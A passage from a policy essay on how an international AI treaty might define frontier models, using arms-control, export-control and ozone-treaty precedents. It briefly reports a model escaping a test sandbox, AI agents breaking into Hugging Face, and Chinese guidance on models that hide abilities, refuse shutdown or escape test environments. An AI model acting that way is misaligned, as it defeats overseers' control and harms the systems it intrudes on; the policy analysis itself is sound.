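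The negotiators finished the text within about five weeks but left the yield threshold blank for President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev to decide. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two tests a year above a megaton (1,000 kilotons), three or four at 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The Soviet delegation dropped the idea because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept, and because a treaty that allowed megaton tests would have been hard to defend.

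Accounts of how the leaders reached 150 kilotons conflict. Timerbaev heard a decade later from a former American official that the US military had wanted 600, that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and that Nixon had then insisted on 150. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) says instead that the American figure rose. In its account, the US arms control agency recommended 75, Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 overnight because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Graves, who had worked to raise the limit, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves* that it ended up at three times the original proposal. His starting figure doesn't match van der Vink and Paine's, but he also describes an increase, and Timerbaev's version is second-hand.

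None of these accounts describes a seismologist choosing the number. Van der Vink and Paine say foreign seismic stations could easily monitor limits of 75, 100 or 150 kilotons, so verification gave no reason to prefer 150. They think the leaders probably chose 150 because it interfered least with American weapons development. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada were damaging buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote Arctic test site.

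The governments did accept the scientists' advice about error. Designers couldn't predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. A compute treaty could include a similar allowance for training runs that slightly exceed their planned total.

This tolerance ended when American politics changed. The two sides were to exchange the calibration data when they ratified the treaty, but the United States didn't ratify it until 1990. Before then, American officials accused the Soviet Union of cheating. Estimates based on Nevada's geology made explosions elsewhere look too large. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, for example, was estimated at 300 kilotons. Ifft says scientists couldn't refute the accusations because the data could support a yield above or below 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine found that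 the estimates were consistent with Soviet compliance, and they accuse opponents of a full test ban of exaggerating the uncertainty. Paine worked for a group that favoured such a ban, but Ifft also says the accusers used estimates that later proved less accurate than British ones.

The negotiators also had to separate weapons tests from nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. The devices are essentially the same, and neither government could prove the other's intentions, so a companion treaty classified explosions by location. Any explosion inside a declared test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful. Both kinds had the same limit of 150 kilotons for a single explosion, so a state gained little by moving a weapons test outside a declared site.

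### The IAEA's "significant quantity"

In the plutonium case, governments agreed on a term and left experts to set the amount it referred to. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The standard inspection agreement aims for timely detection if a country diverts "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it doesn't define the phrase.

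The IAEA gave the task to its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a body of technical experts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the group identified four things that needed numbers: the quantity of material, the time allowed for detecting its loss, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The group submitted estimates in 1977. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a first bomb, allowing for material lost in manufacturing.

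Physics can help determine how much plutonium a bomb needs, but not how many false alarms are acceptable. Suppose a plant processes 7,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. The possible error is 70 kilograms, or almost nine significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. If inspectors raised an alarm whenever 8 kilograms seemed to be missing, they would often accuse an honest operator. If they waited for a discrepancy much larger than 70 kilograms, they could miss enough plutonium for several bombs. The advisory group therefore made recommendations about acceptable error as well as physics, which governments, acting through the agency, still had to accept.

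In 1994 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the NRDC, an American environmental group, argued that a bomb needed far less than 8 kilograms of plutonium. They estimated that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kilogram. The NRDC campaigned for tighter controls, but the basic criticism that the 8-kilogram figure was too high doesn't depend on its estimate, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kilograms. The press reported that August that the IAEA itself considered the threshold too high.

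The agency has nevertheless kept the 8-kilogram figure. A lower figure would require more frequent inspections or more precise measurements, which member states would have to pay for and allow in their plants. It would also make the agency's existing inspections look inadequate. Better technical evidence may not be enough to change a threshold once budgets and access depend on it.

### The definition of a cluster munition

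More than 100 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008. It bans weapons that scatter small explosives, called submunitions, over an area. Many submunitions fail to explode on landing and later kill civilians. The negotiators had to decide whether any weapon with several submunitions was safe enough to exclude from the ban.

Some governments wanted to exempt weapons whose bomblets had a low failure rate, such as 1%. This would have been a kind of capability threshold, because it depended on a test result. The M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct device, seemed to meet the standard in trials. In 2007 Norwegian People's Aid, which clears unexploded weapons, worked with Norway's defence research institute and a weapons consultant to examine M85s used in Lebanon the year before. They found about 10% had failed. Trials usually take place under better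 conditions than combat, where bomblets land on soft ground, trees and buildings. The study did much to discredit failure rates as a basis for an exemption.

Germany and France were among the governments pressing for a different exemption. Their armies had artillery shells that release two large submunitions, each with sensors to find a single vehicle. Campaigners replied that any government seeking an exemption should have to prove that its weapon wouldn't cause the same harm as the banned ones. Article 2 was the compromise. It excludes a weapon only if it meets all five of these conditions:

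- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The article's stated purpose for these conditions is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks from unexploded submunitions. The limit on number restricts the area a weapon can cover, and the minimum weight prevents manufacturers from adding electronics to ordinary small bomblets. Britain had wanted to keep a helicopter rocket with nine small bomblets, but gave it up because it met the limit on number but not the minimum weight.

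No experiment justifies setting the limit in the Convention on Cluster Munitions at nine submunitions rather than ten, but an inspector can count and weigh submunitions without waiting for a war to reveal how often they fail. Field experts had shown that the failure rate, a more direct measure, was unreliable, and the governments then chose figures that suited shells some of them already owned. The United States, Russia and China haven't joined the convention, so the negotiators never had to find a definition that the largest military powers would accept.

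### The controls on "intrusion software"

Governments can decide how much error to accept only if they know about it. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls and have also set limits on computer performance. Its members did not know about the error in their new control when they added hacking tools to their list in December 2013. Britain had proposed the control after reports that companies were selling surveillance software to governments that used it against dissidents.

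To count as "intrusion software", software had to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or alter the way a program runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They didn't control the software itself, partly so that victims wouldn't need a licence to take an infected laptop across a border.

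Security researchers said the definition also described their ordinary work. To prove that a program has a dangerous flaw, a researcher often writes code that defeats its protections and makes it run instructions from outside. The researcher then explains the method to the company that can fix the program. If that company is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of controlled technology. Spies and defenders use the same techniques, and the definition described those techniques rather than the surveillance product that Britain wanted to stop.

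The problem became widely known in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to apply the controls. Hundreds of companies and researchers commented, most of them critically. Google said it might need thousands of export licences. Later that year, legal uncertainty led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a hacking contest in Japan where researchers reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. In 2016 the United States returned to the Wassenaar members to renegotiate the text, and its delegation brought in practitioners, including the security researcher Katie Moussouris.

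In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the wording on systems that operate intrusion software to those that command and control it, and exempted ordinary software updates. The practitioners had a commercial interest in looser rules, but the changes were specific enough for governments to check that the controls still covered the surveillance products. The definition of intrusion software stayed almost the same. The 2013 text had lacked an account of how defenders work, which many defenders could have given before the members adopted it.

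## Who could supply the expertise, and whose interests a definition serves

Negotiators on an AI treaty would also need outside advice, but most of the people who know how to train the largest models work for companies that the treaty would regulate. Several public bodies and non-profit groups have some of that knowledge, but none has a formal role in negotiating a definition because no such negotiation has begun.

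### Possible advisers

The UN's scientific panel on AI has the widest international backing. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40, no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, must disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and don't need UN approval for their findings.

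The panel can publish briefs on subjects it chooses, so it could explain to delegates which models a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations would cover. But it is not allowed to prescribe policy, so recommending one of those figures would probably exceed its mandate. It also deals only with non-military AI. Guterres has encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel (Asianet Newsable, 2026), but the UN's description of the panel includes no right to company records.

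The United States objects to the panel's existence. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. Newsday quotes an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate". IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reports that two of the 40 nominees came from the United States, but the US government would still be unlikely to accept a definition on the panel's authority.

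National AI institutes know more about testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ specialists who test advanced models, and each government pays and directs its own specialists. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, bypassed a sandbox (a closed test environment) at the British institute, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The institute could test K3 without Moonshot's permission because anyone can download the model, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased closed model. A rival delegation might also distrust the institute's results, given that American and Soviet seismologists each backed their own government's position in 1959.

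China's nearest equivalent for drafting definitions is Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes national cybersecurity standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. On 14 September 2026 TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, which it drafted under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists research institutes, companies and the regulator's own data and technology centre among the contributors. Companies therefore take part in the drafting, but the state organises it.

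TC260 isn't a diplomatic body. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the regulator would keep to domestic rules and that a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation would represent China abroad. A Chinese delegation could also draw on the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which has published its own tests of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed risks in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and uncontrolled AI research by AI systems.

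Two American non-profits specialise in measuring frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates how much computation developers use, and METR tests what models can do. Neither represents a government, but they aren't wholly independent of AI companies. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and METR can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

METR also has experience of drafting. In 2023 it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, a document in which a company states what dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR later counted twelve companies with such policies. In 2025 it published a complete sample policy, based mainly on the EU's code of practice, and released it into the public domain, so any developer can copy it (METR, 2025). A small group with no official position can thus supply wording that companies adopt.

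### Dependence on company records

Both methods of counting training compute need figures that usually only the developer has. Outsiders could calculate DeepSeek-V3's total because DeepSeek published the inputs. The leading American developers generally don't publish them for their closed models, so public estimates for the newest ones are mostly missing or very rough. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can count its parameters, but the number of training tokens still has to come from the developer.

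Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores fill some of the gaps, but they wouldn't work for checking compliance. The method overstates the compute of efficient developers and would miss a violation by a company that used a huge amount but got a mediocre model. Inspectors need a figure that doesn't depend on how good the model turned out to be.

Governments have unequal access to developers' records. The European Commission receives developers' own compute figures for models above its threshold. Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public AI service, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The US government lost its reporting rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, and federal negotiators may now have to rely largely on what companies volunteer. The United States could therefore come to the talks with less official data than one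 would expect of the country with the most frontier developers.

Capability thresholds depend on the companies even more. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind itself identifies the levels at which a model could pose severe risk and the procedures for detecting them. New laws increasingly rely on such frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If a treaty also relied on them, a company could change what the treaty required by revising its own policy.

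### The risk of capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain so much influence over a rule meant to govern them that it serves their interests instead of the public's. In treaty talks, this could happen without bribery or deception. If every expert who had managed a training run of 10^26 operations worked for one of five companies, and all five said that counting reinforcement learning compute was impractical, the diplomats would have nobody else to ask for a second opinion.

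Some people in the industry openly want to draft the rules. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, would prefer the companies to design these mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. He may have good reasons, since the companies know what is workable, but they also know which rules would hurt them least.

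Chinese critics make a related argument about the vocabulary. A commentary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems and presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared a proposal for coordination among US companies to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Beijing has an interest in making these arguments, but the complaint about who drafts the rules would hold even if every American safety concern were sincere.

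One reply is to put independent evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed giving an outside evaluator the same access as an employee while a model is in training, with checkpoints that apply once the model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The evaluator could compare a company's compute figure with its logs. Zhao points out that neither American nor Chinese rules currently require this.

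Inside access would reduce the dependence on company statements without ending it. The company can withdraw access unless a law guarantees it, and evaluators would probably have to keep what they learned confidential. A treaty would also need evaluators whom both sides trusted. The United States is unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator see how Anthropic trains its models, and China would have similar doubts about an American at DeepSeek.

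A mixed panel could also supply the expertise. The UN panel combines academics with people from companies and civil society, and its disclosure rules let others judge a member's interests. Excluding everyone with company ties would remove the obvious conflicts of interest, but also most of the people who have recently worked on large training runs. It would be better for company experts to provide explanations and calculations, independent scientists to check them, and governments to choose the threshold. Each group could still argue for its own interests, but in front of people who could spot a bad calculation.

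### The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary

Experts from the United States and China have already tried to compare their vocabulary. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS began a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. It is a "Track II" dialogue, meaning that the participants don't represent their governments. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Two philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

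According to Brookings (2025), the participants found early on that they needed to know what each side meant by its terms to understand each other's views precisely. Each team wrote its own glossary rather than try to agree on one set of definitions, and they used similar headings so that each could see the differences. The Americans published Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) in August 2024, then added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. The nine came from a meeting in Munich where, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides had proposed 20 risk terms.

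The American and Chinese glossaries differ on "cluster", a word that a compute treaty would certainly use. The American glossary defines "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" as groups of robots that coordinate their actions. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) gives, as its first definition of the same term, a collection of AI computing units under unified control, such as a group of servers. The Chinese team took this definition from a national standard. Both meanings are reasonable, but a clause limiting "intelligent clusters" would restrict drones in one reading and data centres in the other.

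The two sides also differ on "loss of control". The American definition requires that people be unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese definition, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), includes this but also covers any system that "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives". If a chatbot invents a court case and its user notices and switches it off, the Chinese definition could count this as a loss of control, but the American one wouldn't. The Chinese text also applies the phrase to terrorists who learn about weapons from a model, which Americans would normally call misuse. A duty to report every loss of control would therefore cover far more under the Chinese definition.

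Translation explains only part of this. The Chinese team found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI and had to create one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no actionable definition internationally either.

The American glossary defines a catastrophic risk numerically, as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Twenty percent is nearly 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. An AI accident that killed a million people in either country wouldn't meet the population test, but one that harmed 80,000 people in Iceland could. Although the definition is precise, it would make a poor trigger for a treaty between large states.

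These definitions have no official status, and Brookings says that government policy will override them. The American glossary has no entry for "frontier model" or training compute, so it gives negotiators no starting point for a compute threshold. The project showed, before anything depended on the definitions, that the same heading can cover two different subjects. The same method could help with the missing terms. Each side could write down what it thinks "training compute" includes, apply that definition to the same ten models, and compare the results.

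### What each party would gain or lose

Governments have said much more about who should make the rules than about how to define the models. The table therefore lists interests inferred from what each party builds or uses, rather than stated positions.

| Party | Definition likely to bind it | Definition likely to spare much of its activity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Training compute, including internal models | Only models offered to the public |
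| China | Capability, including distilled and open models | Training compute with a high threshold |
| European Union | Training compute with a low threshold | Training compute with a high threshold |
| States without frontier developers | Low limits on chips or training | Training compute with a high threshold |
| Large companies | Company size, covering all their models | Capability, if they run the tests themselves |
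| Open-model developers | Capability, with duties that continue after release | Only public services run by the developer |

**The United States.** The American government opposes global governance of AI and has proposed an incident channel with China, but neither position includes a definition of a frontier model. According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel's preliminary report found that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15%. A compute threshold would therefore apply mostly to American companies at first. A ban at today's level would also stop the leading companies while letting others catch up to the limit. American negotiators would have reason to demand that the compute count include distillation, so that a foreign company couldn't stay below the limit by training on an American model's outputs.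 Amodei, who speaks for a company and not for the government, has called for restrictions on unauthorised distillation.

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to play the main role and says no country or company can solve the problem alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). It hasn't said which models a treaty should cover, but the country's laws give some indication of what Chinese officials are used to regulating.

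China's binding rules for generative AI apply mainly to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Some companies must pass a security assessment and file information with the authorities before launch. After launch, they have duties on content, user protection and labelling AI-generated material. Regulators can look back at how a company trained the model, but it is offering the service that triggers the rules. A model used only inside a company may therefore fall outside them, however much computation went into it, and a treaty with the same trigger would have the same gap.

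TC260's guidance goes further than the binding rules. It covers models that improve themselves, hide their abilities from evaluators, refuse to shut down or break out of test environments, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. It grades risk by factors such as where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used, and none of these three is training compute. The law professor Wen Yuheng says in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the framework isn't mandatory but that regulators can use it as a yardstick, which gives companies a reason to follow it.

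*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, published in OhmyNews, infers that American debate concentrates on how powerful a model is and Chinese regulation on what AI does. This is a simplification, since TC260 also considers a system's intelligence, but it suggests why a Chinese delegation might resist a definition based on compute alone. TC260 also lists export controls by "individual countries" as a threat to the AI supply chain. If a treaty covered AI safety risks as TC260 describes them, China could argue that American limits on chip sales were a safety problem. The United States would almost certainly reject that wording.

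**The European Union.** The Commission's president signed the September Call, but the EU hasn't published a compute figure for a treaty. It would probably want one compatible with its own threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so that companies don't have to count compute in two different ways. Most of the developers affected would be foreign, but France and Germany worried about their own companies when the EU set its threshold, and they could do so again if a treaty attached a ban to the same number.

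**Large companies.** The 1,200 signatories don't share one position, and they signed as individuals. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Large companies themselves can handle the paperwork, as Sacks pointed out, so they have more to fear from a cap on compute, which would keep them from using their main advantage. Capability thresholds restrict them less, as long as they choose and run the tests.

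**Open-model developers.** A developer that publishes its weights could comply with a compute threshold, which applies once, when it trains the model, but not with a duty to withdraw or update every copy if someone later discovered a dangerous capability. Zhao notes that releasing weights alone may not count as providing a public service under China's service-based rules. This matters because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models.

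According to TC260, people can remove an open model's safeguards, while outsiders can't easily audit a closed model's. Open models can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, to investigate because more restricted American models were less useful, according to The Standard. A definition that made publication itself unlawful would remove that benefit along with the risk.

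**States without frontier developers.** At the vote on the UN panel, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and asked for their "fair inclusion" in shaping AI governance. A reporting threshold of 10^26 would place no burden on most of them, but a permanent ban at 10^24 could stop them from ever building models like those American and Chinese companies already sell. India has long argued that AI rules mustn't make the gap between countries permanent, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026).

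The Tribune's larger complaint is that Washington and Beijing could settle the terms between themselves and present them to the other 191 UN members as already decided. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before that happens. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS denies that cooperation between the two powers is meant to create a "G2", and argues that no system can work without both. He is right that both must accept a definition, but this gives them a veto, not the sole right to draft it. Other states could prepare a definition, test it on real models and offer it when talks begin. The Council of Europe's negotiators took their definition from the OECD in much the same way.

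## Changing the threshold after signature

A compute threshold starts to go out of date as soon as a treaty fixes it. Better training methods let developers build stronger models without exceeding the compute level at which a ban applies, so the parties may want to lower that level. As training runs grow, more companies also cross the threshold for reporting, which the parties may want to raise. The treaty has to settle who can change a threshold and whether a change binds a state that opposed it.

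### Five ways to change the number

If the compute threshold is in the treaty's main text, changing it requires an amendment. States negotiate the new wording and then ratify it one by one, which in the United States normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. An amendment usually binds only the states that ratify it, so two parties could spend years under different thresholds.

Drafters can instead put the threshold in a technical annex that can be amended more quickly. In one common version, a council recommends a change, which takes effect unless a party objects by a deadline, so a government that does not respond is treated as having agreed.

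A technical body with the power to change the compute threshold could do so within days. States would consent to the procedure when they joined the treaty, without knowing what thresholds it would produce.

A formula can change the threshold without a later decision. Suppose a treaty sets a threshold of 10^24 operations and divides it by three every year. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10^22. If training methods had become six times more efficient each year, the threshold would need to be 4.6 × 10^21 to stop the same capability, so the formula's figure would be eight times too high. If methods had hardly improved, the formula would ban many runs unnecessarily.

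Periodic renegotiation lets every party decide again whether to accept the threshold, but the threshold becomes outdated between meetings. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of six each year, it would fall by a factor of 216 between conferences three years apart.

| Method | Speed | Consent to the new number | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment of the main text | Years | Each state ratifies | Any state, at least for itself |
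| Annex with a deadline for objections | Months | Silence counts as agreement | Often any party that objects in time |
| Technical body | Days or weeks | Given in advance | Whoever oversees the body |
| Formula | Automatic | Given in advance | Nobody, unless the treaty has an override |
| Periodic renegotiation | Every few years | Given each time | Usually every party |

### The Montreal Protocol

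The 1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer goes further than most treaties in binding states to numerical limits they may have voted against. It restricts the production and consumption of chemicals such as CFCs. Article 2(9) lets the parties change the amount and timing of the limits on any chemical already listed. These changes, called adjustments, need no ratification.

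The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. An adopted adjustment binds every party, normally starting six months after the official notification.

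In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote still matters because a lone objector knows it can't stop the others.

The UN Environment Programme's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. Some do little more than change a figure. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995) replaces the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" in the article on HCFCs, a group of substitutes for CFCs. Others changed the treaty's goals. The original text would have cut the main CFCs to half their 1986 level by the late 1990s. After the adjustments, most countries had to stop producing and consuming them by 1996, apart from uses the parties agreed were essential and some production for developing countries.

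According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties agreed the first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and they took effect on 7 March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a later set that was agreed on 7 December 1995 and took effect on 5 August 1996. Both sets took effect about eight months after they were agreed. With the six months' notice before the meeting, the whole procedure takes at least 14 months. That is quick for a treaty, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of eight in that time.

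Under the original CFC schedule, the cut to half would also take effect automatically on a set date unless a two-thirds majority decided otherwise. A compute treaty could lower its threshold on a schedule in the same way, so that states opposed to a reduction would have to gather the votes to stop it.

The power to adjust covers only chemicals already listed. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which states must ratify. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, a majority could lower the threshold for training runs, but the parties would need an amendment to regulate inference.

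The boundary is less strict than it looks, because an adjustment can also change how the parties count. Each listed chemical has a number for the damage it does to the ozone layer, and the parties multiply quantities by these numbers to see whether a country is within its limit. Article 2(9) allows them to revise the numbers. Under a similar rule for AI, a majority could decide that an A100 chip counts as half of an H100 instead of 0.30. A cluster of 50 A100s would then count as 25 H100-equivalents instead of 15, which would put it over a limit of 16 even though the limit had not changed.

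### Who would count in a vote

The Montreal parties changed their voting rule early on. At first, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the large industrial economies. An amendment reproduced by UNEP replaced this condition with a requirement for separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries.

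The two rules would have very different effects on a compute treaty. The United States has most of the world's leading AI computing power. If a change needed the support of states with half of that power, the United States could block any change but China could not, so China would be unlikely to sign.

Separate majorities would suit China better. A change could require a majority of the states that have frontier developers and a majority of those that don't. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. If France, Britain and Canada joined them, three votes out of five would be enough, and neither power could block a change alone. The parties would therefore argue as hard over which states belonged in the first group as over the threshold itself.

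The Montreal Protocol is also an easier case than AI. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs, and no country's security depended on producing CFCs, so outvoted governments lost some money and convenience. If a government were outvoted on training compute, it might believe it was losing a military advantage and would then have much more reason to ignore the result.

### Limits on computer performance

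Export controls on computers show how a group of states can keep changing a technical limit without voting. The Wassenaar Arrangement and its Cold War predecessor, CoCom, repeatedly raised their limits by consensus, even though any member could block a change. Each member applied the agreed list through its own law.

The American limit rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years. It was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991, 7,000 million in 1996, 28,000 million in 2000, 85,000 million in 2001 and 190,000 million in 2002.

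In 2006 the United States began using a new Wassenaar measure, the weighted teraflop. It counts trillions of operations per second on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to some kinds of processor than others. The limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and rose to 8 in 2014, 29 in 2018 and later 70.

In 1995 Seymour Goodman and colleagues at Stanford, working for the US government, gave a rationale for these increases. They argued that a limit makes sense only if it is above the performance of machines that foreign buyers can easily get elsewhere and below the performance that important military work requires. If ordinary machines become good enough for that work, no limit will help. Computer makers also pressed for higher limits because their standard business machines kept exceeding the old ones.

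In 1998, Congress's auditors complained that the Stanford experts' work, which the government had relied on, lacked evidence for its claims about which machines were available abroad and hadn't assessed how countries of concern might use them. A technical body for AI could face the same criticism if it raised a threshold on the grounds that everyone could now reach it, but gave no evidence.

Wassenaar's record is weak evidence that consensus would work for AI. Raising a limit frees companies from needing licences, so few members have a reason to object. But a treaty meant to contain a given capability would have to lower its threshold as methods improved, and each reduction would stop somebody's work. Consensus has also become harder to reach since Russia, a member of Wassenaar, invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several other members have introduced new controls on their own.

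A treaty that lets its parties change a threshold's number but not its unit might leave them stuck with the wrong measure. AI developers mostly train with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a measure based on 64-bit arithmetic misses most of an AI chip's speed. The United States therefore introduced another measure for its controls on AI chips, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits. In *Part III* of a series on security devices built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) infer that the October 2023 version of these controls covered the relevant chips from the fact that widespread smuggling then replaced legal ways around the rules. One government made that revision, a year after the first version.

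### The chemical concentration limits

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states signed in 1993 and which entered into force in 1997, requires them to declare plants that handle certain listed chemicals, but not if a mixture contains only a low concentration of the chemical. The negotiators couldn't agree on what "low" meant, so they left the number to the future conference of the parties.

In 2000, the conference settled on 30% for most of the chemicals concerned. The parties argued over a small group of the more toxic ones until December 2009. One of these, PFIB, is a by-product of making non-stick coatings, so a strict limit would have affected ordinary factories. The parties eventually agreed that no declaration was needed at 1% or below. Between 1% and 10%, a plant is exempt if its yearly amount is small enough. Above 10%, this exemption does not apply.

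In the meantime, governments used their own limits, so a factory that had to be declared in one country could be exempt in another. An AI treaty that promised to set its threshold within a year of signature could end up the same way. Each government would have its own operational definition, and two governments could classify the same model differently.

The Convention has a faster way to change technical parts of its annexes. The Executive Council, a group of elected member states, recommends a change, which is approved if no party objects within 90 days. If one does, the matter goes to the full conference. The parties first changed the treaty's lists of chemicals under this procedure in 2019, when they added the Novichok nerve agents. Scher and colleagues suggest that similar language could make their own draft more flexible. This procedure would help with uncontroversial corrections, but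 a single government could still delay a lower compute threshold by objecting.

### The European Commission's power over 10^25

Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The European Parliament and the EU's Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes.

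No single EU government has a veto, because the Council needs a qualified majority to object. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can advise on which models pose systemic risk and alert the Commission to particular ones, but it can't change the threshold.

The Commission doesn't appear to have used this power, even though the procedure is quick and Bertuzzi reported calls for an update in April 2026. The Act's wording also supports moving the threshold in either direction. The threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, so growth in the largest training runs is a reason to raise it, but improved methods are a reason to lower it.

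A treaty couldn't simply copy this arrangement. EU governments accept the Commission's power because a parliament and a council can block its decisions and a common court can review them. The United States and China share no such institutions.

### MIRI's two councils

MIRI researchers have published two treaty drafts with the same training limits but opposite answers on who may change them.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. A technical body under a Director-General proposes changes to definitions and thresholds. It could base its proposals on tests of models trained with less compute than the ban covers, which would show how capable a model trained with a given amount of compute now is. Each council member can veto the body's decisions, and the council's own decisions require consensus. The two governments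 also pay for the regular budget, and they appoint the Director-General and can recall them.

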